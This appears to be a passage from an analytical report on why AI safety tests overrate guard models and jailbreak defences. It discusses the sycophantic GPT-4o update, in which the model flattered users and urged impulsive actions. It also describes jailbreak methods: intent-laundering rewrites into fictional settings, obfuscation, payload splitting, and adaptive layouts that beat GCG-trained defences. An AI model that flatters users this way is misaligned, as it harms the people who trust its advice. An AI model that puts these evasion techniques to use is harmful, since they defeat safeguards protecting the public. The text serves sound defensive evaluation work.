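Some companies design their products to use the same harm categories for safeguards and tests. Akka's *Hazard reference*, for example, tags both rules and evaluation cases with AILuminate hazards. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard model for Russian and English whose developers used one set of harm categories to balance the training data and to break down the test results. The model ranked third of 35 on nineteen groups of benchmarks, and fifth once the developers removed the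 three groups they had written themselves. They had also used those three groups during development, so shared categories are only one possible reason for the drop.

### When the defence team sees the list

Defence teams and red teams within a company can also end up working from the same list of harms. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with red teams. They report that defence teams who learned the red team's risk categories in advance often strengthened the system against those risks before the test. Red teams then found less with prompts in those categories, and managers encouraged them to try something new instead of testing the known weaknesses thoroughly.

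This can happen without anyone cheating. The defence team's job is to fix known weaknesses, and doing so makes the system safer in the listed categories. It also makes the score a poorer guide to the unlisted ones, because the measured miss rate falls faster than the true miss rate, as it did when the hypothetical team worked on cyberattacks.

Some interviewees tested only what was on a list. One tested a government chatbot for four to five thousand sensitive keywords that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. Another belonged to a team of four that divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. A product manager at an education company said that colleagues usually described misleading content for children as "not good" rather than "harmful", though the company still wanted to test for it. Under a stricter definition of "harmful", the red team would never have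 tested for that content.

Knowing too much about a safeguard can narrow what testers look for, even when they aren't working from a list. A university researcher said that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws in the training, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap".

Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and how it works, including details companies would not publish, but not how common it is or how much it changes a safety score. Ren and colleagues found their participants through social networks and referrals, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. The evidence for the claim about defence teams is also indirect. The interviewee they cite had a manager who told the red team to avoid attacks already documented online, because engineers would have fixed them. This account concerns known attacks and doesn't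 establish that the defence team had seen a list of harms.

An experiment could measure the effect by testing a system before and after its defenders see the list, using prompts for both listed and unlisted harms. Ren and colleagues suggest that red teams still use taxonomies to compare and combine attack strategies, which could help testers notice what a defence has missed.

### A harm in the rules but not in the tests

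In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains which checks the company had run.

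| Check before release | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | They did not stop the release |
| Expert spot checks | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
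| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | OpenAI had none in its release process | – |

OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

People had already identified sycophancy as a harm, unlike wildlife trafficking in the invented example. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of that work had become a test that could block a release. Because the rules already covered sycophancy, comparing them with a complete list of harms would not have revealed the missing test.

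The safety evaluations mainly tested for misuse by malicious users, but this update put ordinary people at risk, including those who asked ChatGPT for personal advice. OpenAI acknowledged that such advice had not been a primary focus and that people were using the model for it much more than they had a year earlier. A list of harms can go out of date when people change how they use a model, even if the model stays the same.

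Training and the user trial also both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The update added a reward based on such ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable, and the trial used them to help judge whether the model was good enough to release. If people tend to reward agreement, their ratings are a poor way to detect that a model agrees too much.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would give more weight to spot checks. The sycophancy evaluations fill one gap, after the harm has occurred. Paying more attention to testers who feel that something is wrong could catch harms for which nobody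 has written an evaluation. OpenAI's own account explains how the tests missed the problem, but it gives no measurements of sycophancy before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the model had changed.

### The case for a standard list

Guard models are hard to compare without a standard list of harm categories. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues could not compare their models with two well-known open models, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, because the categories did not match. They adopted AILuminate's hazards partly so that others could compare and cite their results. MLCommons had similar aims, including giving companies, academics and regulators a common language.

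A taxonomy also helps test writers control what goes into a test. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 records of AI agents carrying out tasks for *ATBench*, about half of them unsafe. They classified risks by source, type of agent failure and resulting harm, then sampled from these categories to decide what each record should contain. Without such instructions, a generator could keep producing the same few obvious scenarios.

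The same control makes it easy to produce training data that resembles the test. Li and colleagues generated another 2,000 records from the same taxonomy and trained a small model on them. Its accuracy at naming the source of a risk in the benchmark rose from 6.6% to 32.2%. It also improved from 81.0% to 87.6% on R-Judge, a different benchmark that uses records of real agents, so some of what it learned applies beyond their benchmark. But the improvement on their own benchmark could come partly from learning its categories and the patterns in its generator's output.

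Publishing the list makes whoever wrote it accountable for what is on it. Anyone can see that AILuminate's first version does not cover bias, and MLCommons had already started work on a bias test. A buyer can look at the grade for each hazard, and a company that wants to use a chatbot for medical advice can see that the benchmark does not check whether the advice is correct.

The whole industry risks settling on the same twelve hazard categories. If guard models and tests all use them, good scores are no evidence about hazards outside the list. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that its collection of published frameworks now contains more than 1,700 coded risks. Frameworks can overlap, and a chatbot prompt can't test for every kind of risk, so the figure is not a count of what AILuminate lacks, but it suggests that choosing twelve categories takes a lot of judgement.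 Developers could keep the standard list for comparisons and use a separately designed one to look for gaps.

### "Other" categories and finer ones

Adding a category called "other" can uncover a missing harm, but the team may overlook it unless they read the individual failures. Suppose the team with ten headings adds this category and asks its generator for 100 more harmful test prompts. Most will probably resemble the existing prompts, but suppose five concern wildlife trafficking and the guard model misses four of them. If it misses 5% of the other 95, the measured miss rate rises from 5% to about 5.4%. Nobody would worry about that change, but anyone reading the failures would see four requests about smuggling animals and know what to fix.

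An "other" category may be more useful to the people who grade responses. Under AILuminate's guidelines, raters must judge strictly by the written policies, whatever their personal views. This makes ratings more consistent, but it means raters have to mark a response as acceptable if it is harmful in a way the policies don't list. A separate box would let them record such harms without changing the score, though only when a prompt happened to draw them out.

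*HaloGuard 1.0* divides harm into 2,416 subcategories, compared with the roughly 9 to 14 categories it reports for each of the other open guard models. It argues that a generator given a broad instruction falls back on a few typical examples, and that narrow instructions make it cover more of each harm. Narrow categories also make it possible to pair each harm with a harmless request that uses similar words, such as an arsonist's question with a fire investigator's.

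Dividing each heading into types should help with gaps inside a heading. Someone who divides "trafficking" this way may well think of wildlife trafficking. It is less likely to help with a harm that fits no heading. Sycophancy, for example, isn't a crime, so dividing a list of crimes into more types would not produce it.

The HaloGuard report names three drawbacks of finer categories: too few examples in some subcategories, inconsistent boundaries between them, and more labelling errors. HaloGuard's makers try to limit these problems by setting a target number of examples for each subcategory and recording which harmless uses are easy to confuse with it. Finer labels were also harder to get right in the agent benchmark, where reviewers checked all 1,000 records and corrected 165 of the finer labels but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe". In a separate check by Li and colleagues, people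 agreed on how the agent had failed only 67.3% of the time.

Combining categories also leaves a test with few examples of each combination. That benchmark has 8 sources of risk, 14 types of failure and 10 types of harm, which makes 1,120 possible combinations. It has 497 unsafe records, so more than half of the combinations have no example. Many of the missing combinations may make no sense, but a score for a single combination would often be based on one record or none.

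Some taxonomies start from harms that have already occurred. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes one that researchers built from 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Its categories depend less on what a designer imagined, but someone still has to notice a harm and report it. This makes the taxonomy more likely to cover excessive flattery, which users complain about quickly, than advice that helps someone smuggle parrots, which the smuggler has no reason to report.

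## Test examples drawn from the same data as the training examples

A team with a complete list of harms could still overrate its guard model if its test prompts resemble the training prompts in ways that real requests do not. This can happen when both sets come from the same public collection or generator, or follow the same templates.

Developers usually hold out a random share of their labelled examples for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they shuffle the examples, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on every part. This gives a fair estimate of performance if future inputs resemble the collected examples as closely as those examples resemble each other.

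Suppose the hypothetical team's generator tends to begin harmful prompts with a cover story, such as a job that would explain the request, and harmless prompts with a plain question. A guard model could do well on the training prompts just by looking for cover stories, and it would do equally well on the held-out prompts because the same generator wrote them. But it would allow a request for help with fraud that gave no reason, and it would block a pharmacist who mentioned their job while asking a harmless question.

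Public datasets cause a similar problem. Many contain only attacks or only harmless text, and each has its own format. If every company email in a collection is harmless, a classifier can label them correctly without checking for attacks. Randomly splitting the collection into training and test sets puts some of those emails in the test set, where the same shortcut works.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

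Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on classifiers that detect jailbreaks, prompt injections and plain harmful requests. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that score a prompt using a language model's internal activity as it processes that prompt. Fomin tested them first by cross-validation and then by leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing.

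In LODO, the tester trains on every dataset but one and tests on the one left out, then repeats this for each dataset. If the datasets are D₁ to D_K, and f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on all of them except Dᵢ, the result for dataset i is:

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

The metric can be any score, such as accuracy. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompt, which left 17 rounds of training and testing. Machine learning researchers already used the method to test image classifiers and other systems on unfamiliar kinds of data, but Fomin found that developers of prompt-attack detectors had not adopted it.

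The main metric was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap reported by Fomin (points) |
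|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B are 16.9 points apart, so one of the figures in that row must be slightly wrong. The four models differ by as much as nine points under LODO, but they look almost identical in cross-validation, so a developer using only cross-validation would have had no reason to prefer one.

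Six of the datasets come with official test sets, but these were no safer than a random split because each comes from the same source as its training set. AUC on them was 0.997. For the jayavibhav dataset, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. For the safeguard dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences mean little.

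The classifier also made more errors on harmless text when its training data included nothing from the same source. The collection includes emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron test emails when other Enron emails were in the training data, and 17.4% when none were. Two of the other datasets consist partly or wholly of emails with attacks hidden in them, so the classifier may have learned to associate emails with attacks.

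Fomin's headline gap of 8.4 points could come partly from mixing scores that aren't on the same scale. The LODO figure pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset. Mismatched scales can't explain the whole gap, because AUC was as low as 0.655 within one dataset, where a single classifier had scored every prompt.

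Easy datasets, by contrast, make the average gap smaller, because the classifiers handled some collections of ordinary instructions almost perfectly under either method. On five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts, Fomin found that accuracy dropped by an average of 12.5 points.

Unfamiliar style is also hard to separate from unfamiliar content. Leaving out the dataset of attempts to extract a password removes its format, but it also removes nearly all the examples of that attack. Developers would want to know about either weakness, though the remedies differ. Some of Fomin's results suggest that the source matters even when the kind of attack doesn't change. AdvBench and HarmBench are both widely used benchmarks of harmful requests. When Fomin left each out of training in turn, the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those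 in HarmBench. Leaving out both at once lowered average detection on the two from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had helped the classifier detect requests from the other.

### Features that identify the dataset

To see what the classifiers relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. A second classifier used these features to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, with 96.6% accuracy compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A malicious-prompt classifier that can recognise the dataset this easily can often infer from it whether the prompt is labelled malicious.

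Fomin then devised a retention metric to find the features that work only when a particular dataset is in the training data. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight. Let w be a feature's weight after training on everything, and w₋ᵢ its weight after training without dataset i. Its retention is:

retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w, over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. When the classifier is retrained with one dataset left out at a time, the weight usually stays near 1.9, but it falls to 0.3 when one particular dataset is left out. The feature's retention is then 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, which suggests that it mostly helped the classifier recognise that dataset. A negative retention means the feature changed from evidence of an attack to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

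Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Of Llama's 14 shortcuts, eight separated malicious from harmless prompts poorly. The other six were active much more often on malicious prompts, so they looked like real signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out one dataset. A developer who checked only how often each feature was active on malicious prompts would have trusted that shortcut.

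Removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed the results under LODO, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The metric is useful for deciding which explanations of a classifier's decision to trust, but not for working out how to build a better classifier.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Fomin tried giving small datasets more weight in two ways, balancing the kinds of attack, and balancing malicious and harmless prompts. None of these improved the overall LODO result. Training the classifier to hide which dataset a prompt came from raised that result by 0.4 points, but the effects on individual datasets varied widely. Deleting the shortcut features from Gemma's classifier gave the largest gain, 0.7 points.

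The most informative failed remedy was removing the 16 directions in Llama's internal activity that best identified the dataset. This lowered the LODO result by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Detection of one kind of email attack improved by 21.4 points, but detection of attacks through an AI agent's tools fell by 34.4 points. The signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't simply remove the first without affecting the second. Fomin did not try every setting for these remedies, and a better method may exist.

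### Withholding whole types of attack

LODO depends on which datasets exist, but a researcher who builds a dataset can control what the test and training prompts share. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 synthetic prompts, about half of them attacks. Akhi built most of the prompts from 12 task templates and 48 short documents, adding either a malicious or a harmless instruction. Both kinds of instruction appeared inside and after the documents, so a classifier could not rely on position, and harmless prompts also used words such as "ignore".

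The training data contained no obfuscation attacks, which disguise an instruction by encoding it, no payload-splitting attacks, which divide an instruction into pieces, and no attacks in other languages. Akhi tested the same classifier design on a random tenth of the training pool, where it was 100% accurate in all three runs, and on a separate test set, where its accuracy averaged 75.5%. Of the 811 attacks in the separate set, 488 belonged to the withheld types. Labelling every prompt in that set as an attack would have been 66.0% accurate.

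In the random split, 70.1% of the held-back prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt, though they weren't necessarily duplicates because the rest of the text could differ. The random split also contained none of the withheld types, so its coverage in the earlier formula was zero for the attacks that the classifier handled worst.

Withholding types of attack from training reduced detection more than changing the wording did. All the documents and malicious instructions in the separate test set were new, yet the classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on. Of the withheld types, it caught 88.1% of split instructions but only 18.2% of obfuscated ones. The set had only eight attacks in other languages, too few to support a firm conclusion.

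The drop of nearly 25 points applies only to this mix of attacks. The classifier missed about 57% of the attacks of withheld types and none of the attacks of familiar types. If the withheld types had made up 10% of the attacks instead of 60%, it would have missed about 6% of all attacks instead of 34%.

Akhi found that more training data of the same kind didn't help, since training on a quarter of the prompts gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. But adding 24 examples of obfuscation and payload splitting raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those two attack types and the harmless prompts. The improvement held when the test attacks used different templates from the 24 examples, so the classifier had not just memorised the templates.

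However, the classifier had learned too broad a pattern. It correctly passed 92.0% of harmless encoded prompts before the addition and 9.3% afterwards. The training data had no harmless encoded prompts, and neither did the test on which the classifier had reached 96.5% accuracy. Akhi noticed the problem only because of an extra set of prompts that put harmless instructions in the same unusual formats.

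A classifier can look almost perfect when its test examples come from the same dataset as its training examples. A detector from the company deepset, trained on one part of deepset's dataset, was tested on human-written prompts from another part. It caught 98.3% of 60 injections and raised no false alarms, while Akhi's classifier caught 22.2% of the same injections. On Akhi's test set, deepset's detector caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts.

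### From a perfect score to zero

The largest drop is reported in *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small attack detector from Quickium, which also made the small guard models trained on AILuminate's hazards. Neves and colleagues also tested ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector of prompt injection. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the project, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They took this as evidence that ProtectAI v2 had memorised public attacks.

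A simpler explanation is that the second test measured a different task. Half of its 200 prompts are plain harmful requests and half are harmless, whereas a prompt injection detector looks for attempts to override instructions. When Fomin tested the same detector on several kinds of malicious prompt, it caught 100% of attempts to extract a password and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but none of the plain harmful requests. Given those results, its failure on JailbreakBench is to be expected, whether or not it had memorised anything.

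The F1 of zero also results partly from where the threshold was set. Neves and colleagues describe it as the best F1 over a range of thresholds. But flagging all 200 prompts would catch every harmful one and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.667, so a search that included very low thresholds would have found at least that score. The detector's AUC was 0.600, which is poor but better than guessing.

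GuardNet's own result also looks weaker under the same calculation. Its F1 fell from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.714 on JailbreakBench, only slightly better than flagging everything. Its developers had used the 50 prompts to guide its design, and they acknowledge that this leaked some information about the test. Its F1 on those prompts was 0.77 at the default threshold. With so few prompts, a few lucky choices could account for much of the difference. Neves and colleagues describe the small test as a feasibility check, which seems about right.

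### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested ten guard models on prompts from public datasets and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts, the best result of the ten, but on only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up about 38% of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts (about 7%). A guard model that lets nearly everything through will therefore be much less accurate on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. Young's other figures can be used to check for this effect by calculating each model's accuracy on harmful prompts alone. The results are ranges because Young does not report how many of the ten new harmless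 prompts each model got right.

| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The change in mix explains almost none of the drop for Qwen3Guard or WildGuard. It explains nearly all of the 26-point drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young praises for generalising best, caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

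The new prompts were also harder. Many public prompts are openly harmful, while Young wrote the new ones to sound like academic research or ordinary business. Young acknowledges that this may have favoured attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. To separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, a tester would also need new prompts that are as openly harmful as the public ones.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. One published attack prompt is a question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another is a request for a shop to ignore its returns policy and refund an eight-month-old purchase. A guard model that lets these through is arguably correct. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they could have agreed on a definition of harm that the guard models' developers never used. With 145 prompts, the margin of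 error is about eight points, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Mislabelled prompts could explain a good part of it.

Young gives the dataset's size as 1,445 prompts, but the rows in the table describing it add up to 1,545. The extra 100 are among the harmless prompts. The accuracy figures fit a total of 1,445, so the mistake is probably in the table, not the results.

Young infers contamination from the drop alone and writes that it "cannot be definitively proven". A guard model that is good at blunt requests and bad at subtle ones would show the same drop. The results do support the narrower conclusion that the model with the best public score was not the best on the new prompts, where five others did better or about as well.

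*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also supports that conclusion. It compared several kinds of detector and found that none was best on every test. Large neural networks did best on data from the training sources and on the main outside test, but a much simpler method based on word patterns remained competitive on a benchmark of difficult injections.

### Prompts that announce their harm

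A safeguard and its test can be linked by similar wording even when they share no dataset. If developers train models to refuse openly criminal requests, and benchmark writers describe harm just as openly, the models will do well on requests that sound like crimes. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench both rely heavily on what they call triggering cues, such as the names of crimes or an explicit wish to avoid getting caught. They argue that real attackers rarely speak so plainly.

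The experiment to measure this effect used GPT-5.1 to rewrite each request. GPT-5.1 replaced the openly dangerous words with neutral ones and moved the request to an invented setting, while trying to keep the harmful aim and the relevant details. Ten models then received the original and rewritten requests, and GPT-5.1 graded their answers. An answer to a rewritten request counted as a successful attack only if GPT-5.1 judged it both unsafe and practical enough to use in the real world.

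| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
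| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| **Average** | **3.9%** | **87.5%** | **10.6%** | **79.1%** |

The average attack success rate also rose from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT, a third benchmark, which Golchin and Wetter had not used to develop the method. For that test they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4. When they let GPT-5.1 rewrite failed requests again, success rates reached at least 90% for every model within a few rounds. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

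It is less clear that the dangerous words caused the difference. The rewriting changed the setting as well as the words, and putting a harmful request into fiction is itself a familiar jailbreak. Golchin and Wetter report results only for the two changes together. They could have changed only the words, then only the setting. They could also have tested harmless requests that contain the same dangerous words, since a model that refuses because of the words should refuse some of those too.

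It is also unclear whether the rewritten requests stayed harmful. Moving a request to an invented world can remove important details, and the answer may then be too vague to help anyone. The requirement that answers be practical should exclude such answers, but the grader judged 98% to 100% of the unsafe answers practical, on average, so it excluded almost none. Either the rewriting preserved the harm very well or the grader was lenient.

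Three human experts checked 100 of the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority view 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. The experts agreed with each other less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the answers fell into one class. If about 90 of the 100 were unsafe, a grader that called every answer unsafe would also agree with the majority view about 90% of the time. Golchin and Wetter do not report a separate check of whether the rewritten requests meant the same as the originals.

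Grading errors would have to be enormous to remove the effect. If a quarter of the successes on the rewritten AdvBench requests were false, the average would still be about 66%, compared with 4% for the originals. Grading was also stricter for the rewritten requests, since an answer to an original request only had to be unsafe to count as a success. Golchin and Wetter have good evidence that low success rates on these benchmarks don't carry over to disguised requests.

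They also suggest that developers' private safety tests and training rely on the same cues. They had no access to either, and infer this from how well the rewriting worked on models from many companies. That is plausible, but models trained on varied wording could also have failed on fiction.

Blunt requests still belong in a test suite, since some people ask outright for something harmful. But the score on these requests is misleading when developers use it to describe how the model would handle someone trying to hide what they want. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals will succeed even more often than someone who only hides their intent.

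### What removing duplicates can and cannot fix

Many developers check for duplicates before they publish a score. The usual method turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. Golchin and Wetter applied it to AdvBench and found that more than 45% of its 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt, at a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. More than 11% had an almost exact copy. Keeping one prompt from each group with a similarity above 0.9 reduced AdvBench to 207 prompts. The same filter removed none of HarmBench's 200 prompts.

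Removing duplicates stops one harm from counting many times. If a model refuses a request to write malware, it will probably refuse ten versions of it, and all ten will improve its score. Duplicates also make a result seem more precise than it is. At an attack success rate of 4%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points for 520 independent prompts but 2.7 points for 207. If a random split puts duplicates in both the training and test sets, removing them also prevents a model from scoring well by memory.

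Success rates on the original requests were low even after Golchin and Wetter removed the duplicates from AdvBench. The 207 remaining requests differed enough from one another to pass the duplicate check, but they still described their harm openly.

Datasets can also have a recognisable style without sharing any prompts. Fomin found exact copies of 10.5% of prompts across the 18 datasets. All of these prompts were harmless, so copying can't explain why the classifiers caught fewer attacks under LODO. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap, because some of them stay in the training data even when the tester leaves a dataset out.

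*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found no near-duplicates between the datasets used to test three released detectors of prompt injection. Biswas set each detector's threshold on one dataset of direct attacks, so that it would flag about 1% of harmless prompts, and kept that threshold for the other datasets. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. All three did badly when instructions hidden in documents changed what the model did without containing anything openly harmful. The duplicate check compared the test datasets only with each other, so parts of them may still have been in some detectors' training data.

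Choosing a similarity threshold is also difficult. At 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench's prompts count as unique, while at 0.99 almost 90% do. A low threshold can remove useful prompts as well as copies. A tool that compares only overall meaning might delete one of two prompts as a duplicate when one is harmful and the other harmless, such as the arsonist's and the fire investigator's questions.

Splitting the data by group solves more of the problem than deleting copies. A team can put all the prompts from one template, generator or dataset on the same side of the split, as Fomin did with datasets and Akhi did with templates and types of attack. The test then measures whether the guard model handles an unfamiliar group. It still covers only the groups the team has, so a harm missing from every dataset remains untested. Fomin also warns that leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing understates the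 gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data when the datasets were made in similar ways.

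## Testing with known attacks when real attackers adapt

A team can split its data by template, generator and dataset and still test a safeguard only against the attack methods the safeguard was trained on. Jailbreaks that work become public through papers, forums and shared datasets. Developers collect them, train the next model to resist them, and report how often the same collection still succeeds. These collections can be large. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) presents a benchmark based on 194,331 crowdsourced attacks. But attackers who find the familiar methods blocked will try others.

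The formula for the measured miss rate treated each type's share of requests as fixed, but attackers can change those shares. Suppose that 1% of attacks using known methods succeed against a chatbot, while 90% succeed using a method nobody has recorded. If the unrecorded method accounts for 1% of attacks, the true attack success rate is about 1.9%. If more attackers learn the method and it grows to half of all attacks, the rate rises to 45.5%. A test built from the known methods would measure 1% in both cases.

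An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular safeguard. Testers use such attacks to try to find unrecorded methods before real attackers do.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem first. They studied adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The attacker usually finds the alteration by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

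Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by processing the image with a step that has no gradient, or by altering it at random. Standard attacks failed because they use the gradient to find images that fool the classifier, but such images still existed. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no gradient with similar ones that did, and averaged over the randomness. This defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. For four of them, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

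One of the other two defences kept 47% accuracy, the best result among the six tested on the same image dataset. Its developers had generated new adversarial images throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the classifier.

By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it, which made it a known attack rather than an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail.

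### A model trained against one attack

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a list of 510 harmful behaviours and a standard procedure for testing attacks on language models. The researchers used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They also released their own model, R2D2, to show how the benchmark could help people develop attacks and defences together.

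Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 against an attack called GCG, which adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model starts to comply. This was more demanding than training on a fixed list of attacks, because at each of 500 steps they took eight prompts from a pool of 180, updated them against the current version of the model, and then trained it to refuse them.

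GCG was also one of the attacks in the benchmark. It succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against the next most resistant models, two versions of Meta's Llama 2. R2D2 did much worse against attacks that worked differently. Two methods in which a second language model keeps rewording the request succeeded 48% and 61% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues noted the weaker results and suggested that developers might need to train on several kinds of attack.

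Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, found that their usual prompt worked on R2D2 for only 8% of 50 harmful requests. They reasoned that the model had learned to refuse one layout, a request followed by an added string. They switched to a layout that included an example of the behaviour they wanted, and the success rate rose to 90%. Adding an automated search for a better string raised it to 100%. The new layout worked less well on Llama 2, so not all models shared the weakness.

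The 5.9% and 100% figures come from different requests and graders, so the gap between them is only approximate. The rise from 8% to 90% doesn't have this problem. It also shows that generating new attacks during training protected R2D2 mainly against the kind of attack it was trained on.

A broad benchmark did give some warning, since its attack-by-attack results showed the 61%. The average was less helpful. R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate of all the models, but three of the sixteen attacks on text models were versions of GCG. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) praises HarmBench for its close connection to training methods such as R2D2's. That connection is convenient for developers, but it also makes it easy to train a model on the same attacks used to test it.

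### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

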